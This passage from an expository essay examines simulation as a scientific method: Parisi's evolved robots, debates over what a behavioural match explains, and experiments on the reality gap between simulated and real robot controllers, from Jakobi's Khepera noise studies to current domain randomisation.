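The weights evolve instead of being set by hand. In the first generation they are random, so the robots cannot tell the two kinds of object apart. They eat little food and some poison, and they die early. A few have weights that make them slightly more likely to approach roundish objects, so they live longer and have more offspring. The offspring inherit their parents' weights with some random changes, which occasionally make an offspring better than its parents. After a number of generations the robots approach the roundish objects and avoid the angular ones. Researchers call this way of producing controllers evolutionary robotics.

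Parisi used the result to define "category" in a way that anyone can check. In terms of behaviour, a robot has the category of food if it treats all the roundish objects alike and the angular ones differently. In terms of the brain, it has the category if all the roundish objects produce similar patterns of activity in the internal neurons and the angular objects produce a different pattern. The group found that the two sets of patterns were mixed up in the first generation's networks and separate after evolution.

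To see why the separation matters, suppose a robot has only two internal neurons, each with activity between 0 and 1, and approaches an object when the first is more active than the second.

| Object | First generation | Approaches? | After evolution | Approaches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round A | 0.2, 0.7 | No | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes |
| Round B | 0.8, 0.3 | Yes | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes |
| Angular A | 0.3, 0.6 | No | 0.1, 0.8 | No |
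| Angular B | 0.7, 0.4 | Yes | 0.2, 0.9 | No |

If each pair of numbers is a point on a graph, round object A starts out 0.14 from angular object A and 0.72 from the other round object. After evolution, the two round objects are 0.14 apart and the nearest angular one is about 1 away, so the same rule for approaching now works.

This definition of a category is clear but rather limited. The robot has only one decision to make about an object, so the way it categorizes the object always matches the way it acts. A person, however, can classify a mushroom as poisonous and still pick it up to show a friend.

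### Hunger and thirst

Another simulation has robots that need both energy and water. Food is green and water is white. Each robot's body stores both and constantly uses them up. Two extra sets of sensory neurons respond to the stores, one when energy falls below a certain level and the other when water does. Parisi calls their activity hunger and thirst. Selection works as before. At first the robots' movements are unrelated to what they need, but after a number of generations the robots that are short of energy look for green objects and ignore white ones, and those that are short of water do the reverse.

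A little algebra shows why this task needs internal neurons. Suppose the network had only a motor neuron that added up its inputs and made the robot approach whenever the total passed a threshold. Let the weights for seeing green, seeing white, being hungry and being thirsty be g, w, h and t. The robot should approach green when hungry and white when thirsty, so g + h and w + t must both be above the threshold. It should ignore green when it is only thirsty and white when it is only hungry, so g + t and w + h must both be below the threshold. But each pair of sums adds up to g + w + h + t, which would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold, so no weights can work. The network needs something between the inputs and the motor neuron, such as an internal neuron that becomes active only when the robot is hungry and sees green.

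Parisi holds that motivations, not external stimuli, are the real causes of behaviour, though he accepts that a stimulus can activate a motivation. The simulation supports the weaker claim that behaviour depends on both, since a hungry robot still has to see something green before it can approach it. A psychologist who recorded only what was in front of the robot would find its behaviour erratic, and would need to know how full its stores were to explain it.

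### What a match leaves open

Parisi says that if the artificial creatures behave as people do, the theory is confirmed and has captured what underlies human behaviour. This claim faces the problem of underdetermination, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, give the example of a nineteenth-century pocket watch. Someone who watches it for a few hours will see that one hand turns 6 degrees a second, another 6 degrees a minute and the third 30 degrees an hour. They can then write a few lines of code to draw an on-screen watch that keeps the same time. But the code doesn't model a spring, so nobody can use it to find out what happens when the hairspring is tighter or when the owner forgets to wind the watch.

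Parisi partly answers this problem by preferring simulations that reproduce many phenomena. A clock program that also had to slow down and stop when nobody wound it, and lose accuracy in the heat, would need something that worked rather like a spring. He also answers that anyone can inspect the inside of the artefact, though they will find only the program's mechanism there.

Kugele and colleagues list five ways in which simulated people would have to resemble real people before findings about the simulated ones could apply to the real ones: their control structures, their surroundings and bodily experience, their personal and evolutionary history, their social and cultural setting, and their institutions. They think nobody can yet defend these resemblances. Even mice, which share much of their evolutionary history with people, are unreliable models for them, and fewer than 8 per cent of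 promising cancer treatments developed in animals have led to successful treatments for humans. Parisi would have agreed with most of the list, since he wanted his robots to have bodies, ancestors, families and laws, but he was more optimistic about what a very partial likeness could explain in the meantime.

### Opaque thought experiments

*Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) gives a more modest account of what simulations are for. In an ordinary thought experiment, a reader can follow the steps from the premises to the conclusion. A simulation's conclusion also follows from its premises, but not obviously, so someone has to run the program to find it.

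In *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, Barandiaran and Chemero give the example of the Baldwin effect, in which what individuals learn during their lives influences how their species evolves. James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896, but biologists could hardly study it in fossils, and learning and evolution are hard to reason about together because they run on such different timescales. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan revived the subject in 1987 with a simulation.

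Suppose a skill needs 20 connections in the brain, each either present or absent, and is useless until all 20 are right. If the settings are random and fixed at birth, about one creature in a million (2²⁰) has the skill. A creature born with ten right settings and ten that it can change during its life has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try. It may well find the right one by trial and error, and selection can then favour creatures that have less to learn. This argument is arithmetical and needs no data on any particular animal, but it doesn't establish that learning has had an important effect on the evolution of any.

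Because the steps are hidden, a simulation can work without anyone understanding it. This is especially likely when controllers are evolved, since selection sets the weights and the researcher sets only the conditions. Parisi's group ran into this problem when it evolved robots with two sexes. After mating, males could breed again at once, but females had to wait. The researchers then tested the evolved robots one at a time. Males mostly chose a fertile female over food but chose food over an infertile female, which makes sense because fertile females were scarce. Fertile females, however, preferred another fertile female to a male. Parisi could inspect every neuron, but he was still guessing when he suggested that "perhaps" females who stay close together are more attractive to males.

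He was better placed than the zoologist to find out, because the group could have evolved a population in which keeping company brought females no extra males and checked whether the preference disappeared. A simulation that surprises its builder is a good reason to do more experiments on it, but until someone does them, both the simulated behaviour and the animal's remain unexplained.

### Why not model a real animal?

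In *Animals Versus Animats*, Webb (2009) objected to models of creatures that don't exist. (An "animat" is an artificial animal, either simulated or robotic.) In the subtitle, Webb asks why researchers do not "model the real iguana". This was a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested in 1978 that they might invent a whole simple creature, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana. One of Webb's main examples was Randall Beer's simulated agent, which evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and so had much in common with Parisi's robots.

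According to Webb, for such a model to matter to biology, "some claim about the physical mechanisms of real animals must be asserted". Its parts must therefore correspond in some way to an animal's parts. Her 2001 article had already said that generality cannot be assumed, but might emerge from studying particular cases. Bechtel, in *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* (2009), agreed, and compared modellers who ignore evidence about real mechanisms to people who refuse to use their good hand. Such modellers lose a source of ideas and a way to check their results.

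Most of the other published replies defended invented animals. Bullock pointed to the Hawk–Dove game, a model that biologists take seriously although it doesn't describe any particular species, including real hawks and doves. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. Two doves never fight, and average 2 points each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4 points. Two hawks fight, and each wins half the time, for an average of (4 − 10)/2 = −3. In a population of doves each gets 2, but a single hawk gets 4, so hawks spread. They stop spreading when they make up 40 per cent of the population, because hawks and doves then both average 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 that each animal averaged when all were doves.

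Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, add the example of the self-replicating machine that John von Neumann described in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He worked out that such a machine must use part of its structure both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. He had no organism in mind, but his result anticipated what James Watson and Francis Crick found in DNA. Husbands (2009), in *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, points out that Grey Walter had no organism in mind for his tortoises either. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, thinks Webb makes a strong case for modelling specific targets but sees many other ways for a model to be biologically relevant.

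Barandiaran and Chemero think that Webb judged all models by a standard meant for one kind. Her robot cricket is a mechanistic model, in which nearly every variable corresponds to something measurable in a cricket. Functional models match only the behaviour. Researchers use generic models to look for principles common to many complex systems, and conceptual models, such as Beer's agent, to explore the ideas inside a theory. Some theorists had argued that a creature needs internal representations of the world to do certain tasks, but Barandiaran and Chemero say that Beer's agent does a task of this kind without them.

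One invented creature is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, provided that people agree on what is inside it. But it does not show how a frog does the same thing, which requires the correspondence Webb asks for. Her critics also concede that invented animals are hard to test. Noble and de Pinedo ask how long Beer's project should go on before the evidence counts for or against his general approach, which they admit is a tough question. They are tired of papers whose main finding is that simple local rules can produce complex behaviour.

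Webb's objection applies more strongly to Parisi than to Beer, because Parisi says that his robots explain human beings, a real species with measurable brains and behaviour. The simulation of round food and angular poison gives "category" a possible meaning, but Parisi does not compare its networks with human brains or its errors with human errors.

### Can a likeness explain the mind?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, attack the idea that people can explain the mind by building one, which they call "makeism". Makeists assume that cognition can be built, and claim that building it is enough to explain it. Some also think that building it is the only way to explain it.

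They again use underdetermination to argue against the second part. A computer, an arrangement of water pipes or a group of people can sort a list by bubble sort, insertion sort or many other methods, and the sorted list looks the same each time. With ten possible methods and ten possible physical forms, an observer who sees only the results has 100 theories to choose from.

Against the first part they offer a mathematical proof. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce an algorithm that behaves like a person by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The conditions are very generous. The data contain no errors or bias, Dr Ingenia may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist within the available memory. The method doesn't have to succeed every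 time, and the algorithm A that it finds only has to do slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe the situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, a random choice is right 5 per cent of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but only gradually, for example as 1/n². With n = 10 the margin is then 1 per cent, so the algorithm would have to be right 6 per cent of the time.

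The proof links this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives sample questions with their answers and must decide whether a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting algorithm on new ones. A score above chance would indicate the first case, and a score at chance the second. But Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the work it takes becomes unmanageable as the problem grows. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's task therefore cannot exist either.

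Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it properly. They also think that cognitive scientists who treat such systems as models of people damage their own understanding.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. The examples come from people in the informal version of the task, but the proof allows any source that a fast program could imitate, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. The theorem therefore means that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of structure, as when people who play chess mostly make legal moves.

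Guerzhoy points out that, if the argument worked, it would also prove that no machine can learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, although neural networks have done so. It would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A better proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to allow for a learning system's built-in biases, which may happen to suit the task. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

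This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds. Another difficulty is that Van Rooij and colleagues say existing systems fail to reach the low bar, but a language model picks a plausible next word for a human sentence far more often than chance would. They expect such successes to break down as situations become more complex. That may happen, but their theorem gives no reason to expect it for human behaviour in particular.

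The argument from underdetermination does not depend on the theorem. A Radboud University news item about later work by van Rooij and Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them. Van Rooij and colleagues do not object to using simulations to show what a proposed mechanism could or could not do. This use is close to the idea of an opaque thought experiment.

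Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, are much more hopeful about building. They argue that progress in AI lets cognitive scientists build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition, and then work out in simpler terms how the models do it. The criticism of makeism is weaker here, because the explanation is supposed to come from analysing the model afterwards. The difficulty is how much analysis this requires. Parisi's group could look at the patterns in a small layer of internal neurons, but Kugele and colleagues note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

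### Children in a virtual world

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes and defends "Virtual World Cognitive Science", a recent successor to Parisi's kind of simulation. Researchers put a simulated agent, with senses and a body it can move, into simulated surroundings and study how its mind develops. The group's platform, VoxWorld, runs on the Unity game engine. Another team's MIMo is a simulated toddler with two eyes and senses of touch, balance and limb position, in a world whose physics is simulated by MuJoCo.

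Oved and colleagues give two reasons for not using physical robots. They think robotics is still far from reproducing animal senses and movement. They also want to know how a mind would cope with different gravity, or with objects that changed their appearance at arbitrary times, and a physical robot can operate only in the actual world.

In their main example, two simulated children, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes howling at night. Each opens a mental "file" for this unknown kind of thing. The next day Abby sees coyotes at a zoo, doesn't connect them with the howling, and opens a second file. Later both children see wolves on television.

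| What the child meets | Abby's file | Billy's file |
|---|---|---|
| Coyotes, heard at night | First | First |
| Coyotes, seen at the zoo | Second | None (he wasn't there) |
| Wolves, seen on television | Second | Second |

Abby now has two files for coyotes, one of which also contains wolves. Philosophers disagree about whether a child like her has the concept of a coyote. Some say it depends on what in the world activates her file, others on how the file connects to her other beliefs. Oved and colleagues say this question doesn't need to be settled. The researcher can see the whole world and everything in both children's heads, so a list of the files and what caused them describes the situation completely.

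But Oved and colleagues tell this story in prose and drawings, and do not report running it as a simulation. A working version would need a rule for when a child opens a new file, and the outcome depends almost entirely on that rule. With a slightly looser rule, Abby would have connected the zoo animals with the howling and ended up with a single file. The researcher's complete view also depends on deciding beforehand which animals are coyotes. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the real world may not divide up so neatly.

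The builders also decide what can happen to a virtual child's body. MIMo can learn to balance only against the forces that MuJoCo calculates, and someone would have to test its controller in a real robot to find out whether the robot stayed upright.

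## Experiments on moving controllers from simulation to real robots

A controller that has learnt to balance a simulated toddler may fail to keep a real robot upright. Roboticists call this difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on a robot the reality gap. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) attributes the gap to the fact that every simulation leaves out most of the world and models the rest slightly inaccurately.

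Even slight inaccuracies in a simulation can add up. Suppose a robot's two wheels are 5 centimetres apart and both should run at 8 centimetres per second, but one runs 2 per cent too fast. The robot then turns by 0.16/5 = 0.032 radians, or 1.8 degrees, every second. If nothing corrects it, after 20 seconds its heading differs from the simulated robot's by 37 degrees. Omissions cause a different problem, because a program has to put something in place of whatever its author left out, and the controller may come to depend on the substitute.

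In 1992, Rodney Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would "completely fail" on real ones. One of his reasons was that real sensors give only a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure, and often return something else entirely.

People who evolved their controllers had a strong reason to simulate anyway, because evolution needs many trials and a real robot can't run them faster than real time. Jakobi gives the example of Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, who used only a physical robot to evolve obstacle avoidance, which is about the simplest thing a mobile robot can do. Each generation took 39 minutes, so 100 generations took 65 hours.

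### Thirty runs at three levels of noise

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how far the warning held for the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. The sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure the light in the room. The team derived general equations for the wheels and sensors from elementary physics, then measured a real Khepera to find the constants.

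For each infrared sensor, the program traces ten imaginary rays across an arc of 180 degrees. If ray i leaves the sensor at an angle θᵢ and meets an object at a distance dᵢ, the sensor's reading is

I = Σ cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b), summed over the ten rays,

where the measurements gave a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4. Take a ray that leaves at 30 degrees and meets a wall 4 centimetres away, assuming that the formula works in centimetres. It contributes 0.866 × (3515/16 − 91.4), or about 111. At 4.2 centimetres it contributes only 93, so an error of 2 millimetres in the wall's position changes this part of the reading by 16 per cent. At about 6.2 centimetres the contribution falls to zero.

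The team set two tasks. In one, the robot had to keep moving round a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or any of four cardboard cylinders. The score was V(1 − √D), where V is the total speed of the wheels and D is how much further one wheel had turned than the other by the end. In the other task, the robot had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

For each task, they evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and with double that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, thirty in all. Each run started with 64 random neural networks, made 1,000 evaluations and took between 40 minutes and an hour. The team then tested the evolved controllers on the real Khepera and marked them out of ten, once for how well they behaved in simulation and once for how closely their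 real behaviour matched their simulated behaviour.

| Task | Noise in the simulation | Quality (average) | Agreement (average) | Agreement (lowest and highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4, 8 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7, 9 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5, 8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4, 8 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6, 10 |
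| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2, 7 |

Agreement was best at the measured level of noise in both tasks. Pooled across the two tasks, the averages were 5.9 without noise, 7.9 with measured noise and 6.1 with double noise. The 2-point lead over the noiseless simulation is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Bias is harder to rule out, because the experimenters did the marking themselves and did not report hiding the noise level from the markers.

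The individual failures are more convincing than the averages because the team could explain them. In the noiseless simulation, one controller always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the room without a collision. A real Khepera never turns through exactly the same angle twice, so on the real robot the controller drifted off its circuit and ran into things, because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

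Another controller had come to depend on noise that was present only in the simulation. It steered towards the lamp like Braitenberg's crossed cart, but when it faced the lamp directly, its two light sensors received too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulation with double noise, random fluctuations kept pushing the readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real Khepera jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller's agreement mark was 2, the lowest of the thirty.

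Good behaviour did not always go with close agreement between simulation and robot. The only controller to get full marks for agreement was a light-seeker that bobbed about in simulation, earning a mediocre 5 for quality, and did the same on the robot.

These results show that Brooks was too pessimistic about robots like the Khepera. Every controller that Jakobi and colleagues tested on the real robot behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation. They admit that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and suggest that Brooks had been working with different kinds of machines. They had trouble even with the Khepera when its infrared and light sensing interfered with each other.

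### Recorded readings and extra generations

The Rome group, whose leader Parisi treated a simulation as a theory in itself, had already moved controllers from simulation to a Khepera robot. Stefano Nolfi, Orazio Miglino and Parisi built their simulation from recorded sensor readings instead of equations. Jakobi and colleagues reported that the evolved controllers worked poorly on the real robot at first but succeeded after a few more generations of evolution on it. They suspected that the readings had been taken at points too far apart, with too few at each point to capture the noise.

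Miglino, Lund and Nolfi describe a later, more successful version in *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*. They again sampled the world through the robot's own sensors and motors, and found that a form of noise they called "conservative" could greatly reduce the loss of performance on transfer. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008) report in *Evolutionary Robotics* that these controllers, simple networks with no internal neurons, worked on the real Khepera. When performance did drop, Miglino and his co-authors could restore it with a few generations of evolution in the real environment.

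Recording has a clear advantage over writing equations because it captures the peculiarities of each sensor. No two sensors are quite alike, yet Jakobi's team used the same equation for all eight. But recordings cover only the objects and surfaces that someone has placed in front of the robot, whereas equations can be applied to a new arena straight away.

Neither method reveals much about the structure of the noise. Programmers usually gave each simulated sensor its own independent random error. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, tested whether real sensors behave this way by placing two light sensors an inch apart and reading them once a second for a minute. Each ran on its own circuit board and battery, so they could not disturb each other through the power supply. Their fluctuations were 98 per cent correlated in a dim room, 76 per cent with the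 overhead lights on, and only 5 per cent when a bulb shone on them from a foot away.

This affects how a controller can steer a light-seeking robot, which compares the readings on its left and right sides. If both readings rise by 5 units together, their difference stays the same, but independent errors of 5 units can change it by as much as 10. A simulation with independent noise therefore makes the comparison look less reliable than it often is.

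Meeden compared two models of sensor noise in simulations of a Khepera robot that had to turn on the spot to face a light while random nudges knocked it off course. One model gave each sensor only an individual error, and the new model added an error shared by neighbouring sensors. Ten times for each model, Meeden evolved controllers in simulation, tested the best one on the robot, continued evolution on the robot and tested again. With 5 per cent noise overall, performance dropped sharply on first transfer under both models, with no statistically significant difference between them. After the additional evolution on the robot, controllers that had begun with shared noise scored 0.795 out of 1 and the others scored 0.763, a statistically significant difference.

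With 10 per cent noise, the two models performed similarly. More realistic noise therefore gave at most a modest benefit, and only after further training on the robot. Meeden's figures also show how much the original simulation missed, since a closer model of the noise did not prevent the initial drop in performance.

### Making the invented parts useless

In the earlier experiment, the team had judged success by comparing the robot's movements with the simulated ones. By 1997 Jakobi counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it did its task reliably on the robot, regardless of how it had behaved in simulation.

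This allowed much cruder simulations. In Jakobi's method, the programmer first chooses a "base set", a small number of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a straight wall. The simulation also contains arbitrary features, which Jakobi calls "implementation aspects". They resemble the implementation details of a psychological model, but the problem here is that they correspond to nothing in the robot's real surroundings.

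Jakobi then gives two conditions that together suffice for transfer. The controller must depend only on the base set, and it must tolerate inaccuracies in how the program represents the base set. The remaining problem is how to evolve such controllers, because evolution selects for anything that raises the score.

Jakobi solves this by changing the arbitrary features at random from one trial to the next. Suppose the simulated floor is always bright, and one controller uses the brightness to find its way and scores 100, while another ignores the floor and scores 80. Selection favours the first controller, even though it would fail if the real floor were dark. If the simulated floor is dark in half the trials, and the first controller scores only 20 in those, its average falls to 60 and selection favours the second.

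Noise that fluctuates during every trial, but always by the same amount, is a reliable feature of the simulated world, and the jittering light-seeker had evolved to depend on such noise. Jakobi therefore also varied the base set between trials, but only by about as much as the programmer thought it might be wrong. With too much variation, no controller could do the task and evolution would make no progress.

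In the first test, a Khepera drove down a corridor and passed a light on one side. At the T-junction at the end, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been, so it needed some kind of memory. The simulation was about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers, and it used a second corridor in place of a T-junction. After the simulated robot had gone a certain distance, the program moved it to the middle of the second corridor and rotated it by 90 degrees, so that it had a wall in front and open space to either side, as at a real junction.

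The simulation had a solid wall behind the robot, where a real junction would have the opening it had just come through. Jakobi treated this stretch of wall as arbitrary, so the sensors facing it gave high readings in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest. Corridor widths and lengths also varied between trials, as did the way the robot moved and how its sensors responded.

Evolution took about 1,000 generations, or three million trials of 15 seconds. On a real robot this would have taken more than 17 months of continuous running, but the computer took about four hours. Jakobi put one typical network on a Khepera and ran it 60 times in real T-mazes of three widths, and the robot turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, although no simulated corridor had been narrower than 13 centimetres.

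The second, harder test used the University of Sussex's "gantry robot", a camera that hung from a frame and moved about an arena as if it were on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and not the white square beside it. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers on the robot itself in about 36 hours. These worked roughly 80 per cent of the time if the lighting was right, but failed completely under the "disco lights", a set of lamps flashing at different rates.

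Jakobi left the disco lights out of the simulation and specified only that a camera pixel aimed at the black wall read between 0 and 13 and a pixel aimed at either shape read 14 or 15. How values arose within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could read anything from 0 to 15, so they gave a controller no useful information. Other random changes allowed for the gantry's warped mirror, loose drive belts and sticking rollers.

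After nearly 6,000 generations, which would have taken more than three years on the real machine, Jakobi tested one network under the disco lights. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In three others, all from the same starting position, the robot failed to notice the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

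These results are impressive for such crude simulations, but they are weaker evidence for the theory itself. Jakobi did not report evolving controllers in the same simulations without the random changes, and each series of trials tested only one network. Comparing the successful gantry controller with the earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because their networks also differed. Jakobi had first tried the earlier type of network in the new simulation, but it never evolved to do the task reliably.

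Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued that simulations would become too slow, or too laborious to build, as robots and their tasks became more complicated. Jakobi replied that the time and work a simulation takes depend only on the interactions the behaviour needs. A Khepera that had to remember ten lights and take ten turnings would need hardly any more code than one that remembered a single light. This argument is persuasive for mazes but would be less so for a robot hand that ties shoelaces, where the necessary interactions are complicated. Jakobi granted that it was too early to say what future robots would need.

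Jakobi acknowledged that evolution in a minimal simulation can use only the features that the programmer has put in the base set, whereas evolution on a real robot can use any feature of the world, including those that nobody has thought of.

### Learning where the simulation is wrong

Jakobi's method needs no physical trials until the end, but the programmer has to judge beforehand which parts of the simulation to distrust. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, which uses trials on the robot to find the simulation's limits and takes them into account when searching for a controller.

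The method begins with an ordinary search in simulation. Occasionally, the researchers run a candidate controller on the physical robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from that in simulation. From these few tests, a learning program estimates a transferability score for all the candidates not tested on the robot. It compares the candidates by features such as how high a walking robot lifts its feet. The search then looks for controllers that do well on both the task and this estimate.

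Suppose a four-legged robot in simulation covers 10 metres by sliding its feet and 7 metres by taking slow steps. On the real floor, it covers 2 metres by sliding and 6 by stepping. An ordinary search would keep improving the sliding gait because it scores higher in simulation. A search that also used the results of the two real-world tests would predict that other sliding gaits will transfer badly, and would turn to stepping gaits instead.

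Koos and colleagues needed only about ten trials on the physical robot, compared with the three million simulated trials for Jakobi's T-maze. Using so few depends on similar controllers having similar errors. If a slight change to a gait made a foot catch on the carpet, tests of neighbouring gaits would not reveal the problem. The method also directs the search away from any gait the simulation gets wrong, even one that would work better on the robot than in simulation.

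### Current methods

Later versions of both ideas are used in robotics today, where the controllers are usually neural networks that learn by trial and error in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey first released in October 2025, describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Networks trained this way have controlled four-legged robots walking over rough ground, robot hands handling objects, and drones that beat human champions in races.

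A simulation of these robots can be wrong in more ways than a simulation of the Khepera. As a battery drains, its voltage drops and the motors can no longer produce their full force, but simulators rarely include batteries. Fingers and objects deform where they touch, and may stick or slip. Motors respond with a delay, and manufacturers often add filters that alter commands before they reach the motors. Users usually have no access to these filters. Even an accurate model of the robot's body can therefore move differently from the real robot.

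One group of methods brings the simulation closer to reality. Engineers measure the robot's masses, friction and delays and put these values into the program, much as Jakobi's team fitted the constants for the infrared sensors. If the equations are inadequate, a neural network can learn the remaining difference between simulated and real movements and add it as a correction. Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for fast drones, adding the forces that their aerodynamic equations had missed. Such a correction can make the simulation accurate even if no one knows which physical effect was missing.

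Domain randomisation, by contrast, leaves the simulation inaccurate. It trains the network in many versions of the simulation, with different masses, delays, textures and lighting, in the hope that the network will cope with the real world as one more version. This is very close to Jakobi's method. Small changes to the masses correspond to his treatment of the base set, and random textures to his treatment of the arbitrary remainder. In a later refinement, the program widens the range of variation automatically as the network improves, which reduces the risk Jakobi saw in demanding too much of a controller too early.

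In other methods, the robot keeps learning after transfer, as it did in Rome, or the network learns to recognise from recent movements what kind of surroundings it is in and adjusts to them. In Meeden's results, the better noise model made a significant difference only when combined with further evolution on the real Khepera, so calibrating the simulation and learning on the robot can depend on each other.

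Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real worlds themselves. They call the difference in a controller's results the performance gap, which they define as

G = |Jₛ − Jᵣ|,

where Jₛ is the controller's expected score in simulation and Jᵣ its expected score in reality. They point out that the performance gap can be small although the two worlds differ, if the controller is robust to the differences.

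A simulation can be useful even when its performance gap is large. Suppose four controllers succeed in 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of simulated trials, but in 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of real ones. The performance gap is 40 percentage points for each, but the correlation between the simulated and real results, another measure in the survey, is 1. An engineer could safely use this simulation to choose the best controller, but not to predict how often it would succeed on a real robot.

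### A working robot and a false assumption

Meyer and colleagues think it is probably good for the engineering and scientific aims of evolving robots to stay somewhat connected. For transfer, though, it helps to separate them, because an engineer wants to know whether the controller works on the robot, while a scientist wants to know whether the result in simulation depended on a false assumption about the world.

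A failed transfer can be very useful to the scientist. Someone who had seen only the simulated light-seeker with double noise might have concluded that noisy sensors help an animal approach a light. The Khepera's jittering exposed the assumption behind that conclusion, and the team could trace the problem to a specific amount of noise.

Successful transfers are less informative, partly because feedback hides errors in the simulation. Suppose a simulated version of Braitenberg's crossed cart turns toward a lamp at 2 degrees per second for every degree its heading is off, but the real cart turns at only 1 because its motors are weaker than the programmer thought. Both carts start 40 degrees off course. After one second the simulated cart is 5 degrees off and the real one 15, but after five seconds both point at the lamp to within half a degree. The engineer has a working cart, but a biologist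 who used the simulation to predict how quickly a moth turns would be wrong by a factor of two.

One experiment evolved controllers in simulation for a small Lego robot that had to explore a white surface with a black border. Meyer and colleagues count these controllers as efficient in the real world, although the robot's real paths differed significantly from the simulated ones. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues had cited what appears to be the same work as a case where a very crude simulation produced significantly different behaviour on the robot. Both descriptions can be true. The result would support a theory that a creature explores most of the surface, but count against a theory about the route it takes.

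The methods that work best for engineers make the problem worse because they are designed to produce controllers that work despite false assumptions. Jakobi's T-maze simulation had a solid wall where the real maze had an opening, and the random readings forced every successful network to ignore that part of the maze. The network's perfect record shows that a robot can choose the correct turning without sensing the opening behind it, but gives no reason to think that a rat does so. The opening is always there in a real maze, and a rat could well use it to tell that it has reached the junction.

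Some recent work, which Aljalbout and colleagues discuss under the heading "Wrong Models, Better Controllers", goes further and gives up accuracy on purpose. In one study, choosing the simulation's physical values to improve control worked better than using the most likely values given the evidence. This is useful to an engineer, but a scientist who treated the chosen values as measurements of friction or mass would be misled, and the robot's success would make the mistake harder to notice.

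To answer the scientist's question, researchers have to test the suspect assumption directly. They can change it in the simulation and see whether the result survives, as Jakobi's team did by evolving controllers at three levels of noise. They can also record a real robot's commands and movements, feed the same commands to the simulated robot, and compare the movements step by step. Because no controller reacts to the simulation's errors, they go uncorrected and are easier to see. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulation is accurate for the robot, so a theory about a moth would still require measurements of the moth.

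When a network evolved in simulation worked poorly on the real robot, the Rome group evolved it there for extra generations. This solves the engineering problem but can leave scientists with less evidence, because the network that finally works is no longer the one that evolved in simulation. Unless the researchers kept the earlier network and compared the two, they can't tell which part of the original result depended on the simulated world.

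## Robots tested against the animals they model

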